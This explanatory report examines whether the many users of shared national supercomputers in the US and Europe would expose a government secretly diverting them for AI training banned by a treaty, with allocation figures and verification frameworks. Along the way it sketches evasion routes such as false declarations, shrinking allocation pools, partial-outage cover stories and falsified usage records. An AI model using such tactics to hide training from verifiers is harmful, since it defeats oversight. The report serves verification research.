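# Shared Use of National Supercomputers as an Obstacle to Secret AI Training

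## What would it mean to divert a shared national supercomputer?

A national supercomputer is a very large computer that a government pays for and that researchers from many universities, laboratories and companies share. It consists of thousands of servers, called nodes. Each node has its own processors and, on most recent machines, several accelerators, which are chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A fast network links the nodes so that hundreds or thousands of them can work on one problem. Scientists use these machines for calculations that are too large for a university's own computers, such as modeling the climate, the plasma in a fusion reactor or the properties of a new alloy. They also train AI models on them, because the accelerators work well for both physics calculations and neural networks.

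This overlap matters for any international limit on AI training, because a government that signed one and meant to cheat might already own a machine capable of some of the forbidden work. Diversion means using a known machine for a forbidden purpose while its declared purpose appears unchanged. A government diverting a national supercomputer would face an unusual difficulty, because other people's work already fills the machine and those people would want to know why they had lost computing time.

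### From proposal to running job

A research group that wants time on the machine writes a proposal, usually in response to an annual call. The proposal describes the scientific problem, shows that the group's software runs well on many nodes at once, and requests node-hours. A node-hour is one node in use for one hour. Reviewers rank the proposals, and each successful project receives an allocation (or award) of a set number of node-hours, which only that named project is meant to use, over a fixed period, often a year.

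A centre's allocatable time is the number of node-hours it expects to have available after accounting for node failures and maintenance. Most of this time goes to the winners of the main competitions. The centre's director can usually award a smaller part, called discretionary time, outside these competitions, for example to a newcomer who needs to test software or to a project that cannot wait for the next competition.

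A project draws on its allocation as it runs jobs, rather than reserving machine time in advance. Members of the project log in remotely and submit jobs, each with a stated number of nodes and a maximum running time. A program called the scheduler queues the jobs and starts each one when enough nodes are free, in an order set by the centre's priority rules. When a job ends, the centre deducts its node-hours from the project's allocation, and the scheduler records the project, nodes, start and end times and outcome in the job log. The centre can use the log to calculate its utilisation, the share of available node-hours that jobs occupied.

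A hypothetical machine with 10,000 nodes has 87.6 million node-hours in a year. If maintenance and failures take a tenth, about 79 million can be allocated. If a government took 8,000 of the nodes for a 90-day secret training run, it would use 17.3 million node-hours (8,000 × 90 × 24). That is about 22% of the year's allocatable time, or as much as seventeen projects with a million node-hours each. Idle time could not cover it. At 90% utilisation, the gaps between jobs add up to only about 8 million node-hours over the whole year, scattered across nodes and weeks. Most of the run would therefore have to use time that other users had been allocated or expected, and for three months those users would have to share the remaining 2,000 nodes.

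An agreement on AI would probably use a different unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP. A basic job log doesn't include that total. It can record that a job held 8,000 nodes for 90 days, but converting that to FLOP also requires knowing how fast the chips are and how well the software used them. The log entries also don't prove what the software was doing.

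### The agreement and the cheat

There is no international cap on the size of training runs, but there are proposals for one, some of them detailed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a set number of FLOP and monitor those between that limit and a lower one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, and they concede that the political will for such a treaty is missing.

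Diplomacy has moved a little since then. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that in November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side explained how this would work. Neither agreement caps AI training. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December, still treats global guardrails as a goal that needs the support of both countries.

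A cap would also need a verifier, meaning a foreign state or an international body that checks whether the parties keep to it. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Part of the trouble is that satellite pictures and intelligence work can show the broad outline of another country's investment in chips and power, but do not reliably show what the chips are computing. A supercomputer at full load would probably look much the same from orbit whether it was running a climate model or training a language model.

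We assume here that the party breaking the rules is a government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also assumes that well-resourced states are the ones trying to evade the rules. This makes a national supercomputer a hard case, because the state that wants to hide the training run also funds the centre, may employ its director and can declare work secret.

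Diverting a national machine would appeal to such a government because the building, power supply, cooling and chips are already in place, and nobody abroad will wonder why they are there. But the appeal has limits. National machines make up a shrinking share of the world's AI computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the public share of performance, including universities, at about 60% in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, when companies held about 80%. A state with large AI companies has other places to cheat. And under a treaty as strict as the draft by Scher and colleagues, any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) would have to sit in a monitored facility, at first with inspectors on the premises. That rule would cover almost any national machine with modern accelerators, making its users' watchfulness a secondary safeguard. Their watchfulness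 would matter more under a looser agreement, or in the years before inspectors and monitoring devices arrived.

### Known machines and hidden machines

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, provides the most useful framework for this problem. It deals with computing on the scale of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months, which is roughly what diverting most of a large national machine would involve. Under this framework, owners of large clusters first declare, in confidence, what they own and what they use it for. The verifier then has to establish that the declared uses are within the rules and that there are no undeclared ones. Each of these two tasks is divided into two checks, making four in total.

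| What the verifier checks | A violation at a supercomputing centre (inferred example) |
|---|---|
| Declarations of use are accurate | The log lists a climate simulation, but the nodes trained a language model |
| The declared uses comply with the rules | The centre openly lists a training run above the limit |
| Known machines have no undeclared uses | The log shows nodes under repair while a secret job ran on them |
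| No hidden machines exist | The state builds another machine in a tunnel |

Diversion is a kind of undeclared use of a known machine. It is closely related to false declaration, because a government that takes computing time can either leave it out of the records or record it under another name. The false name may be the better disguise at a national centre. Baker and colleagues suggest a simple check of whether declared uses are plausible, and give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations. That claim would look odd from an AI company, but weather simulation is routine at a national supercomputing centre.

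Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier classify non-AI work from its code or from how data moves between chips, or, if the work is not sensitive, simply examine it without special protection for secrets. Open examination should be easier at a national centre than at a company, since much of the science there is meant for publication anyway. It stops being easy once the government says that a project is secret.

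Nuclear inspection has the same division between known and hidden sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how inspectors check a state's declared accounts of nuclear material at its declared facilities and look separately for secret facilities. Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The parallel is weaker when it comes to checking the accounts, because inspectors can weigh uranium after it has been recorded, whereas a node-hour leaves no material behind and the main record of it is a log that the suspected party keeps.

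Scher and Thiergart describe a way around this called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did and lets a verifier test the entries, for instance by rerunning part of the declared work. It then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A supercomputer's job log, kept for billing and planning, is already something like that registry, but it lacks the independent test.

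*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements and finds more emphasis on stopping violations at monitored facilities than on finding hidden ones. However, it leaves out ordinary processors, and some national supercomputers have little else. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train large models on the seabed and how others might detect it. No comparable study of a diverted national supercomputer seems to exist, so the answer has to be inferred from allocation rules, operating reports, job data and past cases of misuse.

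Baker and colleagues point out that a government trying to avoid detection will choose the route where detection is least likely, so a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest check. If its many users make a national supercomputer hard to divert, that protects the agreement only as far as company clusters and hidden sites are also hard to use. A government could also take a little computing power from each.

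### Noticing, knowing and telling

Whether shared use is an obstacle to secret training depends on three things: whether people at the centre would notice that computing time had gone, whether they would learn what it was used for, and whether that knowledge would reach a verifier abroad. Even a thousand annoyed users would not necessarily expose a secret run quickly, because they may know only that the queue is long.

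Secretly diverting a shared supercomputer would mean deceiving its users, staff and funders, who each see different things. Users see their own jobs, their remaining balance and how long they wait. They are numerous and have a direct interest in any missing computing time, but they see little of what runs on nodes they are not using. Staff operate the scheduler, the storage and the power supply, so they can find out what a job is much more easily, but there are fewer of them and they work for the centre. Funders see totals, often months later, in reports on utilisation and scientific results. The government that orders the diversion is usually the one that pays for the machine, so the funders to deceive are the officials, auditors and legislators outside the plan and, where several states share the cost, the other states.

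Baker and colleagues list the employees who would know about each kind of violation. A hidden cluster needs builders, suppliers, designers, and finance and legal staff. None of these appear in the list for undeclared work on a known cluster, which consists of the researchers and engineers involved, the officials who give the orders, the specialists who defeat any monitoring devices, and the staff who manage the machine. A government that diverts an existing machine therefore needs many fewer accomplices than one that builds a hidden cluster. But at a national centre, diversion also affects outside researchers who hold awards on the same nodes, a group that neither list includes.

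The chance that this group exposes a diversion depends on more than its size. For any one person, the chance of a report reaching the verifier is the chance that they notice the missing nodes, times the chance that they then learn the purpose, times the chance that they then report it. Suppose the product is one in a thousand. If a thousand users acted independently, the chance that at least one report gets through would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. But users of one machine are not independent, because they all hear the same explanation for the missing nodes, and if it satisfies one of them it will probably satisfy most. The real chance could be far lower, and a second thousand users might add very little to it.

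A report of missing computing time can help a verifier even if the person making it does not know what the time was used for. Baker and colleagues suggest that when signs of a violation are ambiguous, a verifier can ask for clarification, investigate, demand closer monitoring or ask for a temporary pause of the cluster. A credible message that most of a national supercomputer had been unavailable for two months, with no convincing reason, might be enough to start that process. The message would still have to get out of the country, whether through a whistleblower, an interview or a foreign colleague, and the government would have strong reasons to stop it.

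## How is time on American national supercomputers divided?

The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the main American supercomputers for open research and the national laboratories that house them. Frontier is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora is at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. In 2025 the two machines ranked second and third on the Top500, a world ranking of supercomputers, and each can do more than a billion billion calculations a second (Department of Energy, 2025). Argonne also runs a much smaller machine called Polaris.

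Three programmes allocate time on these machines. *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update* (Martin, 2025) gives Argonne's split as 60% for INCITE, a yearly scientific competition, 30% for ALCC, a competition tied to the Department of Energy's own priorities, and 10% for the centre's director to award. A government that wanted most of Frontier for three months would have to take time from one or more of these pools. Some would be much easier to take from than others, because different people choose the projects and the rules give officials different amounts of discretion.

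### INCITE

INCITE stands for Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment. The DOE Office of Science, which funds basic research, started the programme in 2004 with 10% of its high-end computing time. The programme now controls up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora. The office's director originally made the final choice of projects, but a committee now chooses them.

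INCITE's application cycle takes most of a year. The call for 2027 opened on April 8, 2026 and closed on June 15, and awards are due in November. Researchers from universities, companies and government laboratories in any country can apply, regardless of who funds their research. They must show that their work needs a machine of this size. INCITE may refer applicants to one of the other programmes if they request less than a fifth of the average award.

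Each proposal then goes through two reviews. International panels of experts, one for each scientific discipline, judge the science, the team and whether the requested time is reasonable. Staff at the computing centres assess whether the software is ready for the machine, using test results from the applicants. The awards committee consists of the directors of the two centres, their directors of science, INCITE's manager and other senior managers. It selects projects from the panels' rankings, giving most weight to potential impact.

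After a project wins an award, every institution on it has to sign a user agreement before its researchers can log in. The centre assigns the project a member of staff who knows the scientific field and the machine. During the award, the project's leader sends in periodic reports, for example every quarter and at the end of the year, and answers an annual survey. Awards last one to three years, and for the longer ones, reviewers check each year whether the team has met its milestones and whether the scope has changed.

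These duties give project leaders a reason to report lost computing time in writing. A team that got half its expected time in the spring would miss milestones and would naturally explain why in its next report. This is an inference from the reporting rules, and the reports go to the centre rather than to a foreign verifier. Still, a centre hiding a diversion would have to deal with dozens of such explanations at once.

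A government might instead try to enter its forbidden run in the competition under a false description, but outside experts would have to find that description scientifically convincing. INCITE does allow confidential work. A company can keep its results to itself if it pays the full cost of its computing time, and applicants can flag export-controlled data for extra protection. Their proposals still go through the same peer review, however, and may not contain proprietary information. The project would also need a named leader and a believable research team.

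### The 2026 round

INCITE (2025) announced its 2026 awards on November 17, 2025. It received 143 proposals, which asked for more than 141 million node-hours on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris together, and gave time to 75 projects. The year before, it gave time to 81, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 81 high-impact projects*. Fourteen of the 2026 awards went to researchers within ten years of their doctorate, for whom the programme sets aside 10% of allocatable time.

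The fact sheets that INCITE published for 75 projects add up to about 69.4 million node-hours: 37.6 million on Frontier, 29.3 million on Aurora and 2.4 million on Polaris. These sums are slightly low because they omit at least one award, 210,000 node-hours on Polaris for a study of extreme weather. Researchers asked for about twice as much time as they received. Given this demand, it would be hard to believe the excuse that diverted nodes had been free because nobody wanted them.

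American universities and national laboratories lead most of the projects, but GE Aerospace, JPMorgan Chase, the fusion company Type One Energy and NASA each lead one. Institutions in France, Britain, Spain, Israel and Australia lead six in total. Many of the American projects also have foreign members. For example, a nuclear physics project with 750,000 node-hours on Frontier lists seventeen co-investigators, including researchers at two German laboratories and employees of the chip company Nvidia.

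Those foreign researchers may be the most useful sources for a verifier abroad, because they would see their own jobs stall and the American government would have less power over them than over the staff at Oak Ridge. But few of them would think to report a slow queue to a treaty body.

Only 19 of the 75 fact sheets describe renewals. The other 56 projects were new in 2026, although some of their leaders had held INCITE time before. A diversion that ran from autumn into spring would span the new year and so affect two different groups of projects. The new teams wouldn't have had time to learn what a normal month on the machine looks like, so they might accept excuses more readily.

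For 2027, INCITE expected most awards to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours on each machine. Applicants asking for more had to explain the need explicitly and discuss it with INCITE's manager or a centre's director of science. No list of the 2027 awards seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### ALCC

The Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) Leadership Computing Challenge, or ALCC, is named after the DOE office that pays for the machines. It supports risky projects that relate to the department's mission and could have large benefits, brings in new users, and responds to national emergencies. As an example of emergency work, the DOE Office of Science (2009) cited storm-surge calculations for the US Army Corps of Engineers after Hurricane Katrina.

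An ALCC year runs from July to June. In its *Call for Proposals* for 2026–27, the DOE Office of Science said the programme would get between 10% and 30% of allocatable time on each machine, and estimated the available time at 20 million node-hours on Frontier, 16 million on Aurora and 1 million on Polaris. In the 2025 round, DOE awarded more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects from universities, laboratories and companies, an average of about 680,000 each. The 2026–27 year began in July, but no list of its awards seems to be available.

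Government officials have more influence here than in INCITE. Outside scientists and computing experts review the proposals, but an internal working group of DOE programme managers and ASCR's leaders makes the final selection. The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ* says the awards focus mainly on the office's priority areas and "administration priorities". Applicants need a named sponsor or programme manager, and a proposal without that sponsor's support won't be competitive.

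If a government wanted to pass off a secret training run as an ordinary award, ALCC would probably be the better route. Department officials choose the projects and could cite a national emergency or a new priority to explain an unusual choice. But DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information* still asks applicants to describe their software and state how many nodes each run will use and for how long. It also warns that reviewers may never see a request above the programme's size limit. Officials could presumably make an exception to the limit, but a single award that took most of the Frontier pool would look strange next to the others.

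The department also publishes the winners. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Department of Energy announces 25 projects awarded access to Argonne supercomputers* names the leader, institution and subject of each ALCC project there in 2025–26, including work on jet engines, battery electrolytes and the training of large AI models. It doesn't state how many node-hours each project received, so a reader couldn't tell from the announcement alone whether one of them had an enormous share.

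Since 2026, ALCC has had a rule that could turn a diversion into an administrative problem. Projects that use their time too slowly lose some of it on two fixed dates. DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets out the amounts:

| Date | Share of the allocation used so far | Part of the unused balance removed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1, 2026 | Less than 10% | 25% |
| November 1, 2026 | 10% to 25% | 15% |
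| March 1, 2027 | Less than 25% | 50% |
| March 1, 2027 | 25% to 50% | 25% |

For example, a project that receives 1 million node-hours in July and has used only 50,000 by November loses a quarter of the remaining 950,000, or 237,500. If it runs nothing more by March, it loses half of the 712,500 it has left.

Suppose a secret run had filled most of the machine from August to October. Nearly every ALCC project would be behind. Two weeks before the November date, each project leader would get an email showing how little time the project had used and warning of the reduction. Researchers who had spent those months in the queue would have good reason to object, and the rule lets them request an exemption in writing. The department could excuse everyone, but it would have to explain why, and the explanation would confirm to all of them that the problem was widespread.

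Under the same rule, the department can legitimately reuse unused time, since the hours go back to ALCC for other projects. But there would be too few hours for the hypothetical run from the previous section, which needs 17.3 million node-hours (8,000 nodes for 90 days). If no ALCC project on Frontier ran any jobs all year, the November reduction would yield 5 million node-hours and the March reduction another 7.5 million, for a total of 12.5 million.

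### Discretionary time

The director's share has the fewest formal hurdles. Researchers can apply at any time of year, and most want a small award to collect the performance figures that INCITE asks for. Martin also lists other uses at Argonne, such as early scientific work on a new machine and proprietary projects. The DOE's FAQ adds that a centre can use this time to advance its own strategic goals, which could include many kinds of work.

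A secret project could enter this pool without persuading an international panel. However, the pool is only a tenth of Frontier's allocatable time, about 6.5 million node-hours a year, or roughly 34 days on 8,000 nodes. Taking all of it would also shut out newcomers who need test results for their next INCITE proposal, and they would soon complain to the centre.

The 60/30/10 split still appears to hold, though the published rules allow other divisions. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026) offers up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora, and ALCC's share can range from 10% to 30%. If ALCC got only 10%, 30% would remain outside both competitions. On Frontier that is about 19.5 million node-hours, slightly more than the hypothetical run needs.

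Cutting ALCC's share may be the simplest way to make room for a diversion within the existing rules, and it would take few people. In 2009 the head of ASCR set the share, with advice from the directors of the centres. But the department publishes the size of the ALCC pool when it invites proposals. Applicants who saw the pool on Frontier fall from 20 million node-hours one year to 6.5 million the next would ask why.

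### How large is a typical share?

Frontier entered service with about 9,400 nodes. Running all of them all year would give about 82 million node-hours, or slightly more if nodes have been added since. The total available for allocation is smaller and can be estimated from the published pools. It is about 63 million node-hours if the 37.6 million on INCITE's fact sheets are 60% of it, and about 67 million if ALCC's 20 million are 30%. So 65 million is a reasonable estimate for Frontier, and the same method gives about 51 million for Aurora.

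An award of 1 million node-hours is therefore about 1.2% of Frontier's theoretical year and 1.5% of its allocatable year. It would keep 114 nodes busy for a year, or the whole machine for four and a half days. Twelve projects received exactly this amount on Frontier in 2026, and four received more. The median award there was 700,000 node-hours.

| 2026 INCITE project | Lead institution | Node-hours on its main machine | Estimated share of allocatable time |
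|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT, AI models for science | Argonne National Laboratory | 3,000,000 (Aurora) | 5.9% |
| Exploding stars | Princeton University | 2,450,000 (Aurora) | 4.8% |
| Materials that imitate living tissue | University of Michigan | 1,400,000 (Frontier) | 2.2% |
| The outer protein of HIV | University of California, San Diego | 1,228,800 (Frontier) | 1.9% |
| Design of a fusion power plant | Type One Energy | 1,100,000 (Frontier) | 1.7% |
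| Earthquake hazards | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 750,000 (Frontier) | 1.2% |
| Fission and fusion reactors | Pennsylvania State University | 250,000 (Frontier) | 0.4% |

No single project comes close to controlling a machine. The largest award in the round went to AuroraGPT, which is openly an AI training project. Its share of Aurora is more than twice the largest INCITE share of Frontier. INCITE time is also more concentrated on Aurora, where three projects hold a quarter of the hours. Across all three machines, 23 of the 75 projects hold half of the hours, if a node-hour counts the same on each.

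A government can't free most of Frontier by getting one or two cooperative research teams to give up their time. To release 17.3 million node-hours from INCITE alone, it would have to cancel the seventeen largest awards on the machine. If it spread the cuts, each team would lose less, but all 51 INCITE projects on Frontier would be affected, along with those in ALCC and the director's programme. The table below compares the run with each pool.

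| Programme | Who makes the final choice | Node-hours a year on Frontier | Hypothetical run as a share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Committee of centre managers and INCITE's manager | 37.6 million (2026 fact sheets) | 46% |
| ALCC | DOE programme managers and ASCR leaders | 20 million (2026–27 estimate) | 86% |
| Discretionary | The centre | About 6.5 million (inferred) | About 270% |

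These are annual figures, and the shortage during the run itself would be far worse. In an ordinary 90 days, Frontier's projects can expect about 16 million node-hours in total. If the run took 8,000 nodes, the remaining 1,400 could supply at most 3 million. A cut of four-fifths is much too large for a team to attribute to bad luck in the queue, though the centre could still blame a technical fault.

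A slower run would be harder to notice. If the government took 1,000 nodes for two years, it would use about the same number of node-hours, and other projects would lose only about a tenth of the machine. But two years is a long time to keep a secret, and the resulting model could be out of date before it was finished.

### NERSC and the National Science Foundation

At the DOE's third large centre, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley, California, ALCC has a share of the main machine, Perlmutter, but INCITE doesn't. According to NERSC, each of the Office of Science's research programmes has its own pool of time and evaluates proposals in its field, while NERSC's staff decide on exploratory and educational projects. These allocations are small to medium-sized, and many officials help decide them. NERSC's *DOE Allocation Managers* lists six programme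 managers for nuclear physics research alone.

The National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much university research, supports two further programmes. ACCESS allocates time on computers that universities and their partners run, and the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers access to computing for AI. Both mostly serve projects much smaller than INCITE's. Taking over a machine with many small projects would disrupt more people per node-hour gained, but someone with a small allocation might use it only occasionally and might not notice a month of poor access.

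### The Genesis Mission

The biggest recent change in the DOE's computing programme is the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up science with AI. By October 2026 it had selected 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind.)

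The mission doesn't seem to have changed who decides on INCITE or ALCC awards. INCITE's call for 2027, issued after the mission began, keeps the same committee, two reviews and 60% limit. Officials could steer ALCC toward the mission without rewriting its rules, since its awards already follow the administration's priorities, but no published rule requires them to.

New machines may matter more than new rules. StorageReview's *IBM Genesis Mission Award Pairs $50M in Quantum Access* reports that Lux, a system at Oak Ridge, should become the Genesis Mission's first fully operational platform, and that the mission's funded projects were due to start using it in October 2026. Lux isn't among the machines that ALCC offered for 2026–27. If the department gives time on Lux mainly to projects it has chosen and funded itself, fewer independent researchers will have a claim on the nodes. AI training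 will also be normal work there. Both conditions would make a diversion easier to hide on Lux than on Frontier, which is at the same laboratory.

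## How do Europe, Japan and China divide theirs?

The American government owns Frontier and Aurora, so everyone who allocates computing time on them ultimately answers to one authority. Many of Europe's largest supercomputers have more than one owner. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body in Luxembourg, buys supercomputers together with national governments, and each side gets a share of the computing time. A government that took over one of these machines would also be taking the share that belongs to EuroHPC JU, an organisation it doesn't control.

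### Two owners for one machine

The European Commission, the participating states and three private members sit on EuroHPC JU's governing board. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) puts the number of participating states at 36 in October 2025, and EuroHPC JU's *News* reports that Switzerland has since become the 38th. A national centre, called the hosting entity, runs each machine for EuroHPC JU and its own state. The largest machines are JUPITER in Germany, LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. JUPITER is Europe's first exascale computer, in the same speed class as Frontier and Aurora. The smaller petascale machines are in countries such as Slovenia, Czechia and Portugal.

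The EU's share of the time is proportional to its share of the costs. Wood gives a purchase budget of €567.8 million for the exascale machines, of which the EU pays half. For a group of mid-range machines and upgrades, it pays 35% of €153.1 million. The EU also covers half of the running costs of the largest machines and 35% for the mid-range ones. EuroHPC JU, the EU body, therefore manages between 35% of the time on a petascale machine and 50% on a larger one, according to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. On Karolina, a petascale machine in Czechia, the national centre reserves 35% of capacity for EuroHPC projects, according to IT4Innovations' *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025*.

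The rest belongs to the host country, or to the group of countries that paid for the machine. LUMI's arrangement is more complicated, because eleven countries share its national half and each gives out its own part. According to Maj and Ciżnicki's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking resources for Polish researchers* (2025), Poland had awarded 47 grants of LUMI time in eight rounds of its own competitions, which only researchers at Polish institutions can enter. Finland held a separate call for very large projects in early 2026 (LUMI's *Call for proposals open for Finnish researchers*). Sweden's part is only 3.5%, but that was more computing power than the whole of Dardel, a Swedish national machine (Axner, 2021, *EuroHPC JU systems access policies and procedures*). A country in that position would probably notice if its part of LUMI stopped working.

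### How researchers get the EU's share

EuroHPC JU offers its time through several kinds of call, known as access modes. The sizes and durations below come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, a late-2025 presentation by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, and most of the deadlines come from its list for 2026. EuroHPC JU measures awards to industrial AI projects in GPU-hours instead of node-hours. A node on LUMI, Leonardo or JUPITER has four GPUs, the usual type of accelerator, so one node-hour there equals four GPU-hours.

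| Access mode | Size of an award | Duration | Deadlines in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (testing software) | 200 to 2,500 node-hours | 2 to 3 months | First day of each month |
| Development (improving software) | 800 to 4,500 node-hours | 6 to 12 months | First day of each month |
| Regular | 20,000 to 1.8 million node-hours | 12 months | March 30, September 4 |
| Extreme Scale | 100,000 to 3 million node-hours | 12 months | May 4, October 19 |
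| AI for science | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 6 months | Six dates from February 27 to December 11 |
| AI for industry: Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | None, always open |
| AI for industry: Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | None, always open |
| AI for industry: Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU-hours | 3 to 12 months | About two a month |

LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call* gives April 27 instead of May 4 for the first Extreme Scale deadline.

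The small awards need only a technical check, and a company can get onto a machine within two working days through Playground. These awards are too small to hide a large training run. If a company used its 5,000 GPU-hours over three months, it would keep just over two GPUs busy. But the largest industrial award is 2.4 million GPU-hours. If a company could use all of it in three months, it would occupy about 1,100 GPUs, or 8% of Leonardo's. An industrial innovation group judges applications for that award within about two weeks, compared with four months for a Regular proposal and six for an Extreme Scale one.

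For Regular projects, a committee of international scientists and engineers ranks the proposals and recommends awards, according to EuroHPC JU (2025). The governing board then approves the selection. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists the board's decisions on a Regular round in July 2026 and an Extreme Scale round in November 2026. The host government has a seat on the board, but it can't add a project to the EU's share by itself. In the American ALCC programme, by contrast, the department that owns the machine also chooses the projects.

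The board can grant computing time without an open call. Axner explained that the first access policy, adopted in 2021, let it give a small percentage of the time directly to strategic European initiatives or in an emergency. Destination Earth, an EU project that builds detailed computer models of the planet, receives time as a chosen initiative, and in October 2026 the board endorsed its selection for 2027 and 2028. A secret project could use the same route only if the board cooperated, and the board publishes at least the titles of such decisions.

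AI projects also have faster routes. Under EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), winners of certain EU start-up prizes and research projects that already have EU funding get AI time without another evaluation, and they have priority over other applicants. The policy lets EuroHPC JU give up to 25% of the EU's share to AI for science and up to 30% to AI for industry. On a machine where the EU holds half of the time, that comes to at most 27.5% of the whole machine. So even if EU officials were willing to help a government with a forbidden run, they couldn't openly classify most of a machine as AI work without changing their own policy.

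Regular awards last a year and start in mid-August or mid-February, so at any time about half of these projects have had at least six months to learn how the machine normally behaves. Their teams can therefore recognise a sudden shortage more easily than teams on an American machine in January, when many INCITE teams are new.

A centre could use the rules on extensions to calm its users after a diversion. Maj and Ciżnicki report that a Regular or Extreme Scale project can get one extension of up to three months, for up to 20% of its original allocation. If a diversion took 80% of a machine for 90 days, a project that used its time evenly through the year would lose just under 20% of its allocation, and the maximum extension would cover the loss. The centre could offer this to everyone and blame a technical problem. But the extra hours would compete with the next group of projects, which would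 then find the machine too full.

### How large is a typical European share?

By October 2025, EuroHPC JU had awarded 145,161,896 node-hours to 2,334 projects since the first machines opened, Wood reports. That is an average of about 62,000 each, but the average includes a great many small tests. A presentation by EuroHPC JU from November 2024 gives totals for the larger kinds of award, from which averages are easy to calculate:

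| Access mode | Projects | Node-hours awarded | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Scale | 75 | 63 million | 840,000 |
| Regular | 189 | 26 million | 138,000 |
| AI and data-intensive | 25 | 1 million | 40,000 |

Extreme Scale projects made up about a quarter of all projects but held 70% of the hours. These averages mix machines with and without GPUs, so they are only a rough guide to what one project gets on one machine.

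LUMI's GPU section has 2,978 nodes, which would provide about 26 million node-hours a year with no downtime. An average Regular award would be 0.5% of that, enough to run 16 nodes all year. An average Extreme Scale award would be 3.2%. The largest AI-for-science award, 90,000 node-hours over six months, would be enough to run about 20 nodes continuously for that period.

The Regular calls also cap each project's time on each machine. IT4Innovations lists caps of 150,000 node-hours on LUMI's GPU section and 220,000 each on the GPU sections of Leonardo and JUPITER. These are about 0.6%, 0.7% and 0.4% of what each section could deliver in a year, assuming 3,456 nodes for Leonardo and about 5,900 for JUPITER. The Regular round is small on these machines. It seems to have offered only about 309,000 node-hours on LUMI's GPU section, enough for two projects at the cap or fifteen at the minimum.

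The 3 million node-hours at the top of the Extreme Scale range would be 11.5% of the capacity of LUMI's GPU section, though an award that large probably makes sense only on the large CPU-only sections. No ordinary European award comes close to filling a machine, and the typical Regular award's share is less than half that of a typical award on Frontier.

### What a host government would owe

Suppose Finland wanted to run a secret training job on 2,400 of LUMI's GPU nodes for 90 days. In that time, all of LUMI's GPU nodes together could supply about 6.4 million node-hours, and the EU's half would be 3.2 million. The remaining 578 nodes could supply only 1.25 million. Even if the centre gave all of that to EU projects, they would get less than two-fifths of their time, and researchers in all eleven partner countries would get nothing.

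Finland could not decide alone to put its own priorities first, because the computing time it took would be owed to the EU and ten other states. An American president can redirect time on Frontier by persuading or replacing American officials, but a Finnish minister has no such power over officials in Luxembourg, Warsaw or Stockholm.

EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2023), a draft contract for mid-range machines, details how the EU body could obtain the computing time it is owed. The contracts for LUMI and JUPITER may differ. Under the draft, the centre must record everyone's use of the machine in a form that auditors can trace, deliver the EU's percentage of the available time each month, and give all users the same quality of service.

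Every quarter, the centre sends in monthly figures, including the number of jobs submitted, completed and failed in each queue, the average job size, the average wait, and the number of jobs each project leader submitted. The centre must explain any month in which jobs used less than 75% of the machine. Each March it submits an audit report on the past year's use. EuroHPC JU can send its own staff or outside auditors to the site with seven days' notice, and the European Commission, the EU's anti-fraud office and its Court of Auditors can also make checks.

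If the centre recorded the machine as idle during a secret training run, it would have to explain the low use. If it recorded the run as ordinary work, the average job size and waiting times would jump. It could falsify the figures, but the EU pays its part of the running costs according to the hours allocated to EU projects, so inventing those hours would be a false claim for EU money. That would give the anti-fraud office a reason to investigate even if nobody suspected an AI treaty violation.

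A long breakdown would also be a poor cover story. Under the draft contract, the centre must tell EuroHPC JU within 48 hours if an outage makes the whole machine unavailable for more than a day, and the two then set up a joint crisis unit. EuroHPC JU also has a contract with the machine's supplier and could ask it what had broken. A partial failure would be a better cover story, because it wouldn't trigger the crisis unit.

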